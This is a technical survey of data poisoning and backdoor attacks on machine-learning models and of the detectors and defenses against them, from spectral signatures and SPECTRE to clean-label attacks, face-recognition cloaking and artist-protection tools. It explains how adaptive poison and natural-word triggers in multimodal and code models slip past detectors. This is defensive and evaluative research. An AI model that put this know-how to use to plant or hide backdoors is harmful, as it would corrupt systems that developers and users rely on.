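A tight group of poisoned samples evaded the SVD filter on linear models by pulling the main directions toward itself. The same pull helps the spectral score detect poisoned samples, because the score measures samples along the top direction instead of outside it.

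Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which the score must work. Suppose that poison makes up a share $\epsilon$ of a class, that the clean samples have mean $\mu_D$ and the poisoned ones mean $\mu_W$, and that neither group has a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction. If

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\epsilon},$$

then some cutoff exists with less than a share $\epsilon$ of the clean samples above it and less than a share $\epsilon$ of the poisoned samples below it.

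If $\sigma = 1$ and 250 of a class's 5,000 samples are poisoned, then $\epsilon = 0.05$ and the two means must lie at least $\sqrt{120} \approx 11$ apart. With only 50 poisoned samples, $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and the required distance grows to $\sqrt{600} \approx 24.5$.

The gap between the means adds $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2$ to the variance of the class along the line between them, so less poison requires a wider gap. With 250 poisoned samples and a gap of 11, the added variance is 5.7, well above the 1 that ordinary variation can reach, so $v$ points close to that line. With 50 poisoned samples and the same gap, the added variance is only 1.2, and $v$ may point elsewhere.

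A filter based on total distance would miss the poison in both cases. If the representation has 4,096 dimensions, each with variance 1, a clean sample lies about 64 from the clean mean and a poisoned one about 65. But if $v$ lies exactly along the line between the means, the 250 poisoned samples have an average score of about 109, compared with about 1.3 for the clean ones. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the score may also work for poison that lies closer to the clean mean.

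In the main tests on CIFAR-10, the attacker added 250 or 500 poisoned images to one class. The filter left 57 of them in the worst case and none in about half of the cases. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the rate at which a network trained on clean data makes the same mistake. With a budget of 250, the filter discarded at least 3,500 clean images, or 7% of the dataset, but accuracy did not fall. Merging cats and dogs into one "pets" class, which makes the clean samples more varied, did not hide the poison.

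Tran and colleagues saw these signatures as a barrier to anyone designing a backdoor. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) soon reported poison that got past it. The researchers told the filter which class to search and let it flag 135 images when only 100 were poisoned. The filter still found none of the poison for most pairs of classes, and almost half for the pair where it did best. The researchers attribute this to the fact that the poisoned images were not separated from the clean images of the target class.

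A developer who fine-tunes may also lose the amplification that the method relies on. Cinà and colleagues describe a common setup in which the developer keeps the feature layers of a downloaded network fixed and trains only the classifier on top. The poison then cannot change the representation, so a detector can use only the difference between poisoned and clean examples that the fixed layers already produce.

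### SPECTRE and uneven variation

Even the simple single-pixel backdoor can escape the spectral filter if the attacker uses a moderate number of poisoned images. In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found that the backdoor only became effective at around 64 poisoned images and worked 63% of the time with 125. Between 64 and 256, the filter removed clean images instead of poisoned ones, and the attack succeeded more often than with no defense. The filter removed the backdoor completely when the attacker used 512 or more.

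The filter fails here because clean representations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the clean variance is 100 along one direction and 1 along the line between the clean and poisoned means. In the example above, the gap between the means added 5.7 to the variance along that line, which would bring it to only 6.7. The filter then ranks samples by an ordinary difference, such as the background of the photograph, and discards unusual clean images.

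SPECTRE corrects this by whitening, which means rescaling the data so that clean samples vary equally in every direction. If $\hat\mu$ and $\hat\Sigma$ are estimates of the mean and covariance of the clean representations, it replaces each representation $h$ with

$$\tilde h = \hat\Sigma^{-1/2}(h-\hat\mu).$$

The clean variance is then 1 in every direction, and the extra 5.7 stands out. The estimates have to describe only the clean samples. If the developer whitened the data with the covariance of the whole class, including the poison, the rescaling would also reduce the variance to 1 in the direction that reveals the poison.

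The developer doesn't know which samples are clean, so SPECTRE uses a robust estimator, a procedure whose result changes little when a small share of the samples are bad. Its guarantee requires the clean data to follow a Gaussian distribution and the number of samples to grow with the square of the number of dimensions. For 4,096 dimensions, the square is about 17 million, but a CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 images. SPECTRE therefore first projects the representations onto a smaller number $k$ of leading directions. The projection may lose the direction that separates the poison if $k$ is too small, and the estimates become unreliable if $k$ is too large. In one test, even $k = 60$ failed completely, and Hayase and colleagues added a procedure for choosing $k$.

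After whitening, SPECTRE scores each sample by

$$\tau_i = \frac{\tilde h_i^{\top} Q\, \tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)}, \qquad Q = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma - I)}{\|\tilde\Sigma\|_2 - 1}\right),$$

where $\tilde\Sigma$ is the covariance of all the whitened samples. With $\alpha = 0$ the score is proportional to the squared length of $\tilde h_i$, so every direction counts equally. As $\alpha$ grows, the score approaches the squared projection on the top direction alone. Hayase and colleagues use $\alpha = 4$, which gives extra weight to several suspicious directions at once.

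Several directions matter because an attacker can split the poisoned data among several triggers during training and combine the triggers at test time. When 250 poisoned images were split between two single-pixel triggers, ranking by the top direction left 97 of them in the data, ranking by length left 69, and the combined score left 30. Against the ordinary single-pixel attack, SPECTRE removed the backdoor completely at every poison budget tested.

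### Poison that mixes with clean samples

SPECTRE makes a small separation easier to see, but it still needs some separation to work. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could shrink the separation by changing only the training data. Earlier attacks that did this also required control of the training process.

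This attack differs from BadNets in two ways. First, some images carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. To classify these images correctly, the network has to combine the trigger with the ordinary content of the image, which brings the representations of poisoned and clean samples closer together but also weakens the backdoor. Second, to compensate, the attacker uses weak and varied versions of the trigger in the training data and the full-strength trigger at test time. The variety also keeps the poisoned samples from clustering together.

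Qi and colleagues made one version of the attack with a faint pattern blended over the whole image and another with small patches. In the main tests on CIFAR-10, each attack used 150 mislabeled images, plus correctly labeled images containing the trigger. The team tested activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and SCAn, a 2021 detector that also analyzes clusters in the representation.

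| Detector | BadNets poison removed | Adaptive blend removed | Adaptive patch removed | Attack success after defense, blend | Attack success after defense, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 100% | 0% | 0% | 76.0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 0% | 0% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
| SPECTRE | 100% | 6.9% | 0% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

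SPECTRE's failure here is the most significant because it had removed at least 96% of the poison in each of six non-adaptive attacks. The older detectors were already unreliable. Activation clustering caught none of the poison in two of the six. The share of poison removed can also be a poor measure of protection. Spectral signatures removed about 63% of the poison in two other attacks, but after retraining, one attack succeeded 1% of the time and the other 96%.

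Both parts of the design were necessary. Without the correctly labeled trigger images, SPECTRE removed 67% of the blended poison and cut the attack's success rate to 9%. Without the weak and varied triggers, the attack worked only 52% of the time before any defense. Using less poison was not enough on its own. When Qi and colleagues cut an ordinary blended attack to 50 images, SPECTRE still removed 84% of them.

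The attack also has limits. With about 1,000 mislabeled images, the detectors began to work again because the network learned a strong signal for the trigger despite the correctly labeled examples. Even with 150, Qi and colleagues could find a direction along which poisoned and clean samples differed by training a linear classifier on labels marking which were which. A real defender has no such labels, but a better detector might find that direction without them. Qi and colleagues leave open whether poisoned data alone can remove the difference completely.

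### Backdoors that look like natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that the difficulty isn't limited to any one detector. Outlier detection comes from robust statistics, where proofs usually assume something about the clean data, such as that it follows a Gaussian distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Without one, they argue, nothing in the dataset distinguishes a malicious trigger from any other feature.

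In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet pictures of cats and left the labels alone. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The poisoned pictures were fairly realistic and correctly labeled, so a dataset nobody had tampered with could also contain many cats in hats and produce the same model. Some backdoors exist without an attacker. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet photograph can make a model classify it as "tennis ball", and on CIFAR-10, adding antlers to other animals makes a prediction of "deer" more likely.

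Every detector depends on some assumption about the data or the attack, and an attacker can try to violate it. The detectors above assume that poisoned and clean samples form separate groups, but Qi and colleagues suppressed this separation. Neural Cleanse assumes a small trigger, an assumption that fails for larger triggers such as a hat. Inverse Self-Paced Learning assumes that poisoned samples don't help the model classify clean ones, but correctly labeled poisoned samples can help.

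Khaddaj and colleagues support their claim with examples rather than a theorem, but the reasoning holds for the case they describe. If an attacker and an honest photographer could have produced the same dataset, no test of that dataset can reveal which of them did. But a developer often has other information, such as records of who supplied each image or a small set of trusted samples. The developer also may not need to know anyone's intentions, because a model that takes a hat as evidence of a cat has a fault worth fixing, whoever caused it. The argument also doesn't make every backdoor hard to find. Most attackers don't copy a natural feature, and the detectors in the table caught nearly all of the BadNets poison.

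### Searching for the strongest feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues chose one tied to the attacker's goal: the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define strength by what happens when the training set gains one more example of a feature. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be the model's average output on samples with feature $\phi$ after training on exactly $k$ other samples that have it, where a higher output means more confidence in the sample's given label. The strength is

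$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k).$$

A feature is strong if adding one more training example that contains it changes the model's output a lot. A rare dog breed is a strong feature because one more picture of it helps the model recognize the breed much better, whereas one more picture with grass in it changes very little. A backdoor trigger must be strong at some point as poisoned examples are added to the training set, because it has no effect on a model trained without them and produces the attacker's chosen output in a model trained on all of them.

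To measure strength without knowing the trigger, the detector trains 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. For every image, it fits a linear formula that predicts the networks' output from which samples were in the training set. The formula's weights estimate how much each training sample supports that image's label. Poisoned samples support one another strongly, so the detector searches for a group with unusually high mutual weights. Finding the best group exactly is computationally intractable, so it runs many approximate searches and removes the 10% of samples that appear most often in the results. If the strength assumption holds by a sufficient margin and the linear formulas are accurate enough, the exact search provably finds the poisoned samples.

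The experiments covered eight settings, with poison making up between 1.5% and 10% of the training data. Before the defense, the networks correctly classified between 11% and 76% of the images with a trigger. Afterward they classified 83% to 85% correctly, but their accuracy on clean images fell by about two to three points. Inverse Self-Paced Learning did slightly better in six of the eight settings but much worse in one where the poisoned images had correct labels.

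SPECTRE did surprisingly badly in these tests. When mislabeled poison made up 1.5% of the data, SPECTRE raised accuracy on images with the trigger only from 19.9% to 20.2%, whereas Qi and colleagues had found that it removed nearly all the poison in ordinary attacks. The two groups used different networks and implementations. These tests also used five times as many poisoned CIFAR-10 images as Qi's (750 versus 150), but more poison should make spectral detection easier, so the amount alone probably doesn't explain the failure.

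The strength assumption failed in one setting, with 5% mislabeled poison. A random half of the data already contained so much poison that adding another poisoned image made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets restored the signal. Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed the problem by inspecting samples they knew were poisoned. A real defender could not do that, but could try several subset sizes.

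An attacker might also settle for a weaker backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues reply that some natural feature would then be a better trigger, so a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one. But the attacker usually wants a particular wrong answer, and a natural feature that strongly indicates a tennis ball is of no use to someone who needs a stop sign read as a speed limit.

The eight settings did not include the adaptive poison of Qi and colleagues, which is the obvious next test. Its correctly labeled trigger images should reduce how much the samples with the trigger support one another. The influence filter in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, which also scores samples by their effect on the model, lost recall when the attacker planned for it. Computation is another obstacle, since few developers could train a large model thousands of times to clean one dataset.

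### When the attacker trains the model

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved a much stronger result in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) for an attacker who trains the model and hands it to the victim. For certain simple models, they showed that no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from one trained honestly, even if the tester can read all the parameters and the training data. The proof relies on the assumed difficulty of a mathematical problem used in cryptography, and it doesn't apply to an attacker who can only add samples to a dataset. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) addresses how to build such a backdoor in practice for one of these models, which passes its inputs through random wave functions and learns only a linear classifier on top. An undetectable backdoor may still be removable,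 and *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) studies how to remove a backdoor without detecting it first.

### What stealth costs the attacker

An attacker who can only poison data has to consider both detection and removal of the backdoor. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) argues that researchers overestimate such attackers by testing detection and removal separately. Adding a lot of poison creates a backdoor that survives attempts to repair the model but is easy to detect, while adding less makes the backdoor harder to detect but easier to remove. Even a developer who suspects nothing can repair every model as a precaution, provided the repair reduces accuracy only slightly.

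Their own repair method needs a small set of trusted images, equal to 1% of the training data on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on ImageNet. With those images, their defenses countered all six published attacks they tried, including both adaptive attacks of Qi and colleagues, and accuracy fell by at most 2%. They also built a detector that examines the trained model instead of the data. It compares a suspect model with a repaired copy and checks whether the original reacts more strongly to small changes in the input.

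The results of Qi and colleagues partly support this trade-off. As they increased the number of correctly labeled trigger images from 0 to 450, SPECTRE's removal rate fell from 67% to zero, but the attack success rate before any defense also fell, from 89% to 57%. The patch version evaded SPECTRE entirely and still worked 97.5% of the time, so it did not show the same trade-off. It was weak only against attempts to repair the model.

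It is uncertain how far this generalizes. The six attacks came from earlier papers, so nobody had designed them to survive this repair. Unlike activation clustering and spectral signatures, the defense also needs trusted data. The trade-off between evading detection and resisting removal seems to apply only to attackers who poison the training data. Lukas and Kerschbaum found that an attacker who can edit the model's parameters directly can make a backdoor harder both to detect and to remove.

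### Newer models and ordinary words as triggers

Researchers have since tried spectral signatures on other kinds of models. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models of program code, where poisoning 1% of the training data gave a 100% attack success rate. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (2026) uses a different trigger for each input, so the poisoned samples share no fixed pattern. On handwritten digits, its poison had a spectral outlier score of 0.101, compared with 0.122 for a clean reference sample and 0.205 for BadNets, so removing the highest-scoring samples would not single it out.

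Triggers can also be ordinary words. In *Adjustable Text-Guided Backdoor Attacks with Natural-Word Triggers on Multimodal Pretrained Models*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that process images and text together. In their example, a shop's search system returns the attacker's chosen product whenever a customer's query contains the word "T-shirt". The attacker doesn't have to do anything after training, because customers type the trigger themselves. Screening queries for strange patterns would not help, since the queries are genuine.

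This resembles the case Khaddaj and colleagues described with hats. The word "T-shirt" already appears in clean training data, and Zhang and colleagues found that its frequency there strongly affects the attack success rate. Clean samples that pair the word with a correct answer probably act much like Qi and colleagues' correctly labeled trigger images, weakening the backdoor but also making it less distinct. Zhang and colleagues don't always want the highest success rate, because a search system that returned the same product every time would arouse suspicion. They added a way to adjust the backdoor's strength during fine-tuning, which requires access to the training process as well as the data.

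Activation clustering and spectral signatures would also need changes to work on such a search system. Both compare samples that share a class label, but a model that retrieves products has no small, fixed set of classes. A developer could group training samples by the product they lead to, but many products would have too few samples to reliably estimate what is normal.

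## Poisoned images made for a model the poisoner cannot see

A person checking the dataset could have noticed the wrong labels on the BadNets images, but clean-label poison is labeled correctly. The attacker changes only the pictures, often by no more than 8 or 16 steps on the 256-step scale of each color value. Attackers usually can't see the victim's network, so they have to calculate these changes on a surrogate model. If the surrogate differs too much from the victim's network, the poison fails, even when the developer has done nothing to stop it.

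### Two ways to poison with correct labels

Suppose an attacker wants a network to label one particular photograph of a parrot, the target, as "dog". In a feature collision attack, the attacker starts from an ordinary dog photograph $x_b$ and searches for a picture that still looks like that dog but has almost the same internal representation as the parrot. If $f(x)$ is the network's representation of an image and $x_t$ is the target, the poisoned image is

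$$x_p = \arg\min_x\; \|f(x)-f(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2.$$

The first term pulls the image's representation toward the parrot's, and the second keeps the image close to the original dog picture, so anyone who labels it will call it a dog. When the developer trains a classifier on these representations, it learns to label representations near the parrot's as "dog". The attacker does not have to alter the parrot photograph.

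Two later versions, Convex Polytope and Bullseye Polytope, surround the target with several poisoned images, designed so that the target's representation is an average of theirs. A linear classifier that labels all the poisoned images "dog" must give any such average the same label, so it also labels the target "dog".

Feature collision works best when the developer keeps a downloaded network fixed and trains only the last layer. If the developer trains the whole network, $f$ changes and the collision may come apart. Gradient matching, the method behind a 2020 attack named Witches' Brew, suits this case better. The attacker would like the training set to contain the parrot with the label "dog", but can't put it there. Instead, the attacker adjusts $M$ dog photographs until their average gradient points in the direction that the mislabeled parrot's gradient would:

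$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i), y_i)\;\approx\;\nabla_\theta\, \ell(f_\theta(x_t), y_{\text{dog}}).$$

Each training step that lowers the loss on the poisoned dogs then also makes the network more inclined to call the parrot a dog.

Both calculations need a network, either $f$ or the parameters $\theta$. When the attacker publishes the images, the victim's trained network usually doesn't exist yet. The attacker therefore trains a surrogate and hopes that the poison transfers to the victim's network. The changes are tiny and exploit how one network responds to particular pixels, so another network may not respond the same way.

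### How ordinary changes break published attacks

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues rebuilt four published attacks on CIFAR-10 and then changed one part of the setup at a time. The attacks were feature collision, Convex Polytope and two clean-label backdoors, one of them the hidden-trigger attack that had evaded the spectral filter. They measured each success rate over 100 trials with randomly chosen images and networks.

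| Setup | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As first published | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard optimizer and augmentation | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4% | same setup | 80% | 18% |
| Network pretrained on different data | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Victim's network unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | same setup | 2% |
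| Pixel changes of at most 8 steps | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |

(The main text gives 19% for Convex Polytope with augmentation, while the appendix gives 12%.)

Augmentation, which means randomly flipping and cropping the training images, works as a defense against poisoning. Most developers already use it because it improves accuracy, and in these experiments it raised a ResNet-18's accuracy from 87% to 95%. The choice of network matters just as much. Two of the attacks were originally tested on variants of AlexNet, a 2012 design that few developers would still choose, and feature collision almost stopped working on the more common ResNet-18.

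This accidental protection can fail when the attacker has a copy of the developer's pretrained network. Convex Polytope reached 100% success in a test where the developer trained only the last layer of such a network and the attacker had an exact copy of the rest. Many developers download their pretrained networks from public collections, where an attacker can download them too.

The size of the dataset also changed the results, even though 1% of the images were poisoned each time. Convex Polytope succeeded every time with 5 poisoned images among 500, but only 26% of the time with 500 among 50,000. For the clean-label backdoor, the success rate rose from 6% on the smaller dataset to 92% on the larger one. The percentage of poisoned images alone is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous an attack is.

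Feature collision and Convex Polytope also depended on the target being one exact photograph. Flipping the target horizontally cut feature collision's success to 7% and Convex Polytope's to 40%. An attacker who wants a camera to misidentify a real car from changing angles would have a much harder job than one targeting a single photograph.

For a fairer comparison, Schwarzschild and colleagues then ran six attacks under identical conditions. When the developer trained from scratch with 500 poisoned images, five of the attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. Witches' Brew averaged 26%, and did better when the victim's network matched the surrogate. With images made using a ResNet-18, it worked on 45% of ResNet-18 victims, 25% of MobileNetV2 victims and 8% of VGG11 victims. When the developer trained only the last layer, Bullseye Polytope worked 85% of the time if the attacker had the victim's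 network and 8.5% otherwise.

An attacker can recover much of this loss by calculating the poison on several networks at once. An appendix to *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* reports this result for feature collision attacks on networks the attacker had not seen, with a training set of 2,500 images.

| Poisoned images | Success with one surrogate | Success with several surrogates |
|---|---|---|
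| 50 | 7% | 19.5% |
| 100 | 5% | 33% |
| 250 | 17% | 69% |

The largest of these budgets is a tenth of the training data, which few attackers could supply. When the researchers searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the most common source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. An attacker who controlled 10% of one class would hold only 0.01% of a dataset with a thousand equal classes. Still, a developer shouldn't assume the attacker chose the wrong surrogate. Some poisoned text also transfers between different language models.

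### Training against simulated poison

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, tried to make this protection deliberate. They started from adversarial training, an established defense against inputs that an attacker manipulates after training. In adversarial training, the developer alters training images in the most misleading way available and trains the network to label them correctly regardless. Geiping and colleagues replaced the misleading inputs with simulated poison. For each small batch of training images, the algorithm does the following:

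1. It splits the batch at random. In the main tests, about three quarters of the images play the part of poison and the rest play the targets.
2. It picks a false label for the targets, namely the label that occurs most often among the "poison" images.
3. It runs a short poisoning attack, which alters the "poison" images slightly so that training on them would push the network toward the false label.
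4. It puts the two groups back together with their original, correct labels and updates the network on all of them.

The developer needs no trusted data and doesn't have to guess the attacker's target. The developer also has an advantage over any real attacker, because the simulated attack runs on the actual network in its current state instead of a surrogate. The simulated attack can therefore use 5 optimization steps instead of the 250 that Witches' Brew uses.

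In 20 trials with 1% poison, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time against ordinary training and never against the defended network. Training against gradient matching also helped against other attacks. Bullseye Polytope's success rate fell from 80% to 8% when the developer fine-tuned the whole network, and the rate for MetaPoison, which approximates the attacker's nested optimization problem more directly, fell from 70% to 10%. With only 20 trials, however, an attack with a true success rate of 14% would still have about a 5% chance of failing in all of them.

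Plots of the representations suggest why the defense works. In an undefended network, the poisoned dog images cluster around the parrot image and cause the network to classify it as a dog. In the defended network, fewer of them get close to the parrot, and those that do are classified as parrots, as if they were mislabeled parrot photographs.

The protection reduced accuracy on clean images from 92.0% to 88.3% and lengthened training from 16 minutes to 4 hours and 14 minutes. A developer whose training run already takes weeks could hardly make it sixteen times longer.

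Geiping and colleagues tested their defense against attackers who adapt to it. They point out that an attacker with an ordinary surrogate would fail against almost any change to the training procedure, so beating such an attacker proves little. In the most effective adaptive attack they found, the attacker retrains the surrogate with the same defense and settings, then calculates the poison on that surrogate. They also tried simulating the defense's extra poison during the calculation, but this made the optimization so difficult that the attack got weaker. The success rates above come from adaptive attacks wherever the researchers could build one, and when the developer fine-tuned a pretrained network, the attacker knew its defended parameters exactly. This is better evidence than most defenses have. The researchers were also well qualified to attack their own defense, since several of them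 had designed Witches' Brew.

The defense was weaker against visible triggers. In one test the attacker placed a small patch on 5% of the training images. The backdoor worked 70% of the time when the patch was a noisy checkerboard and 80% when it was a browser's logo. When the developer practiced on patches of random noise, the rates fell to 30% and 66%. Practicing on patches cut from other photographs lowered both, but only to about 26%. The developer therefore has to anticipate roughly what the trigger will look like.

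The filters based on internal representations did better against one of these attacks, Bullseye Polytope. When the developer retrained only the network's last layer, activation clustering and spectral signatures both cut the attack's success rate from 100% to zero, with almost no loss of accuracy. Adversarial poison training cut it to 10% and lowered accuracy by about three percentage points. Bullseye Polytope gathers its poison around one spot in the representation, which makes the poison easier to catch with a filter that looks for groups. The researchers also set the filters up with the exact number of poisoned images, which helped them perform well.

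### Random noise and the cost of adapting

In *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) looked for similar protection with fewer drawbacks. They observed that clean-label poison is fragile. To give a dog photograph the gradient of a mislabeled parrot with only small changes, the attacker needs a very particular combination of pixel values, and moving away from it in almost any direction weakens the effect. Their defense therefore adds noise to every training image.

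It does this in two ways. After five passes through the data, it calculates one fixed disturbance per image, as large as possible without changing what the network predicts:

$$\epsilon_i = \arg\min_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \zeta}\; D_{KL}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\epsilon)\,\|\,f_\theta(x_i)\big) - \lambda\|\epsilon\|_2.$$

Here $f_\theta$ gives the predicted probabilities. The first term measures how far they shift, the second rewards larger disturbances, and $\zeta$ caps the change to any one pixel value. The defense then adds fresh random noise to every image at each training step.

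Liu and colleagues compared it with other defenses against gradient matching, using 20 poisoned versions of CIFAR-10.

| Defense | Attack success | Accuracy on clean images | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 93.5% | – |
| Activation clustering | 45% | 87.7% | 1 h 1 min |
| Capped and noisy gradients | 5% | 75.7% | 38 min |
| Adversarial poison training | 0% | 91.3% | 4 h 30 min |
| Friendly Noise | 0% | 91.5% | 37 min |

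On this test, Friendly Noise matched the protection of adversarial poison training in about a seventh of the time. It did worse when the developer trained only the last layer, where Bullseye Polytope still succeeded 35% of the time and accuracy fell from 92% to 79%. The carefully calculated part of the noise may be unnecessary. In a separate test, plain random noise drawn uniformly from a range twice as wide stopped every attack and left accuracy at 91.6%, although two other kinds of random noise of that strength lowered accuracy by about four points.

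Liu and colleagues argue that no attacker could feasibly adapt to the noise. If the noise moves each of $p$ pixels up or down by a fixed amount, there are $2^p$ possible patterns, and the attacker would have to prepare for all of them.

This argument is weak because the attacker only needs poison that works on average, not under every noise pattern, and a modest random sample of patterns is enough to estimate that average. The developer relies on the same fact, since the network learns to classify noisy images after seeing a minute fraction of the possible noise. Liu and colleagues mention that earlier attackers overcame random flips and crops by including some in their calculations. Noise may well limit the attacker for a different reason, which is that poison may have to be less potent to survive noise as large as the changes the attacker can make. Measuring how much less potent would require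 a strong adaptive attack rather than a count of the possible patterns.

Their one adaptive test is inconclusive. They used Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor that worked 83% of the time without a defense and 22% of the time against Friendly Noise. When the attacker included random noise when calculating the poison, the rate was 31%, and adding samples of the optimized noise gave about the same figure. Liu and colleagues conclude that the adaptive attacks cannot succeed, because the differences lie within the margin of error. But that margin was eight or nine points on each figure, so the test could easily have missed a real improvement, and the measured change favored the attacker. A better test would have the attacker train the surrogate with the full defense, the reply that Geiping and colleagues found strongest, rather than change how the poison is calculated.

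### Photographs that have to fool future models

Some people poison data to protect themselves from face recognition. Companies build face recognition systems from photographs they collect on the web, and tools such as Fawkes (2020) and LowKey (2021) let users alter their photographs before posting them. Fawkes had 500,000 downloads by April 2021. A typical system turns each photograph into a list of numbers and identifies a new face by finding the closest list in its collection. The tools shift the posted photographs' numbers away from those of the user's real face, so that an unaltered picture from a security camera finds no match or the wrong one.

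People who poison their own photographs to resist facial recognition use the same technique as hostile clean-label attackers, including surrogate models, but their task is much harder. They have to defeat every system that anyone trains on the photographs for as long as their face remains recognizable, while a hostile attacker may need to corrupt only one training run.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, measured how much a company gains by acting after the photographs are fixed. They used about 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each run, they altered all the photographs that one person had supposedly posted, using a tool at its strongest setting, and measured how often a system failed to recognize that person in new, unaltered photographs. They repeated this with 20 people. The tools worked against WebFace, a standard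 face recognition model, with error rates between 55% and 77%, compared with 8% for people who had not used them.

A company that knows about the tools can train its model to recognize people despite them. The researchers ran the tools on photographs of 265 other people and trained WebFace to recognize each person in both the original and the altered versions. They only had to run the tools, not know how they worked. The retrained model recognized users of Fawkes and LowKey as reliably as it recognized everyone else.

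A company can also wait for a newer model that the altered photographs don't fool. The first version of Fawkes substantially raised the error rate only on WebFace, its surrogate. Version 1.0, from April 2021, caused a 100% error rate on its newer surrogate and worked on several older models, but failed on MagFace, a model published the month before. LowKey worked on MagFace but failed on a face recognition model that the researchers built from CLIP, where its users' error rate was 16%, about twice the rate for unaltered photographs. Neither MagFace nor CLIP was designed to resist these tools.

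A separate experiment with ordinary ImageNet pictures suggests that such decay is general. Researchers altered test pictures to fool four networks available in 2015, and counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the top five guesses. The four networks' accuracy fell from 93% to zero. On the same altered pictures, a network from December 2015 scored 36%, and a vision transformer from October 2020 scored 86%. The researchers were attacking trained networks instead of poisoning new ones, but both kinds of attack depend on transfer from a surrogate.

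Updating the tool does not protect photographs that are already online. When half of a person's pictures carried the first version of Fawkes and half carried version 1.0, the error rate on version 1.0's own surrogate was only 6%, because the system could match new photographs to the older half. A single unaltered picture online also weakened the protection considerably. A company could also ignore everything posted since the tools first appeared and use only earlier photographs, although this would not work for people who had none.

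A company may not have to give up accuracy to counter the few people who alter their photographs. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues built a system that consults a robust model only when the most accurate model is unsure, which happened for fewer than 2% of clean images. The system was at least as accurate as MagFace on ordinary photographs. A detector trained on 25 people's pictures was also tested on photographs of 20 other people. It found 99.8% of the altered pictures, and 99.8% of the pictures it flagged were altered. A company can use such a detector to discard altered pictures when it has others, and the researchers warn that the police could use one to single out people who try to hide.

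These tests used cropped portraits and only one resisting user at a time, which made the company's work easier. They also counted only the system's first guess, which may understate the risk, since an investigator might be satisfied with a list of fifty names. A tool that altered each user's pictures according to a secret random rule might stop companies from training against it, but nobody had designed one, and a company could still wait for better face recognition models. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legal limits on face recognition. They also worry that the tools could do harm by persuading cautious people to post photographs they would otherwise have kept private.

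### Artworks and image generators

Glaze protects artists from having their style imitated. A person can fine-tune an image generator on about twenty pictures by one artist to produce new pictures in that artist's style. The generator first uses an encoder to compress each picture into a shorter representation. Glaze makes small changes to an artwork so that the encoder represents it as if it were in another style. An imitator who trains on the altered pictures should then get poor imitations of the artist's style.

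In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, at their strongest settings. For each of five historical and five contemporary artists, they fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and asked it for pictures of ten subjects. Glaze's protection weakened considerably even before they tried to remove it. This happened because they used a common fine-tuning script that differed slightly from the one in Glaze's original tests, and artists cannot control which script an imitator will use.

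The researchers then tried four ways of removing the protection:

- adding a little random noise to the pictures;
- passing the pictures through a second image generator, which tends to wash out unnatural detail (a method named DiffPure);
- adding noise and then enlarging the picture with a program trained to clean up noisy images;
- searching for a clean version of each picture with the help of the generator's own encoder.

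The first three need no access to the inside of the generator, so they would also work on a commercial service that lets customers fine-tune a model. Glaze's designers had already tested enlarging images after JPEG compression and reported that Glaze resisted it. Adding noise instead of compressing the images was enough to defeat the protection. A small change by the other side had also undone favorable test results for the filters on spam classifiers.

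Hönig and colleagues paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to compare the copies with pictures from a generator trained on unprotected art. The raters judged style and general quality separately, and the two judgments largely agreed. All three tools could be bypassed, and the better methods produced copies that the raters could not distinguish in quality from copies of unprotected work. Most raters were probably not art experts. The researchers had wanted artists as judges, but most of those they asked were reluctant to help expose weaknesses in tools that artists use. Hönig and colleagues argue that lay opinion still matters because the customers an artist might lose are mostly lay people.

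### How the toolmakers answer

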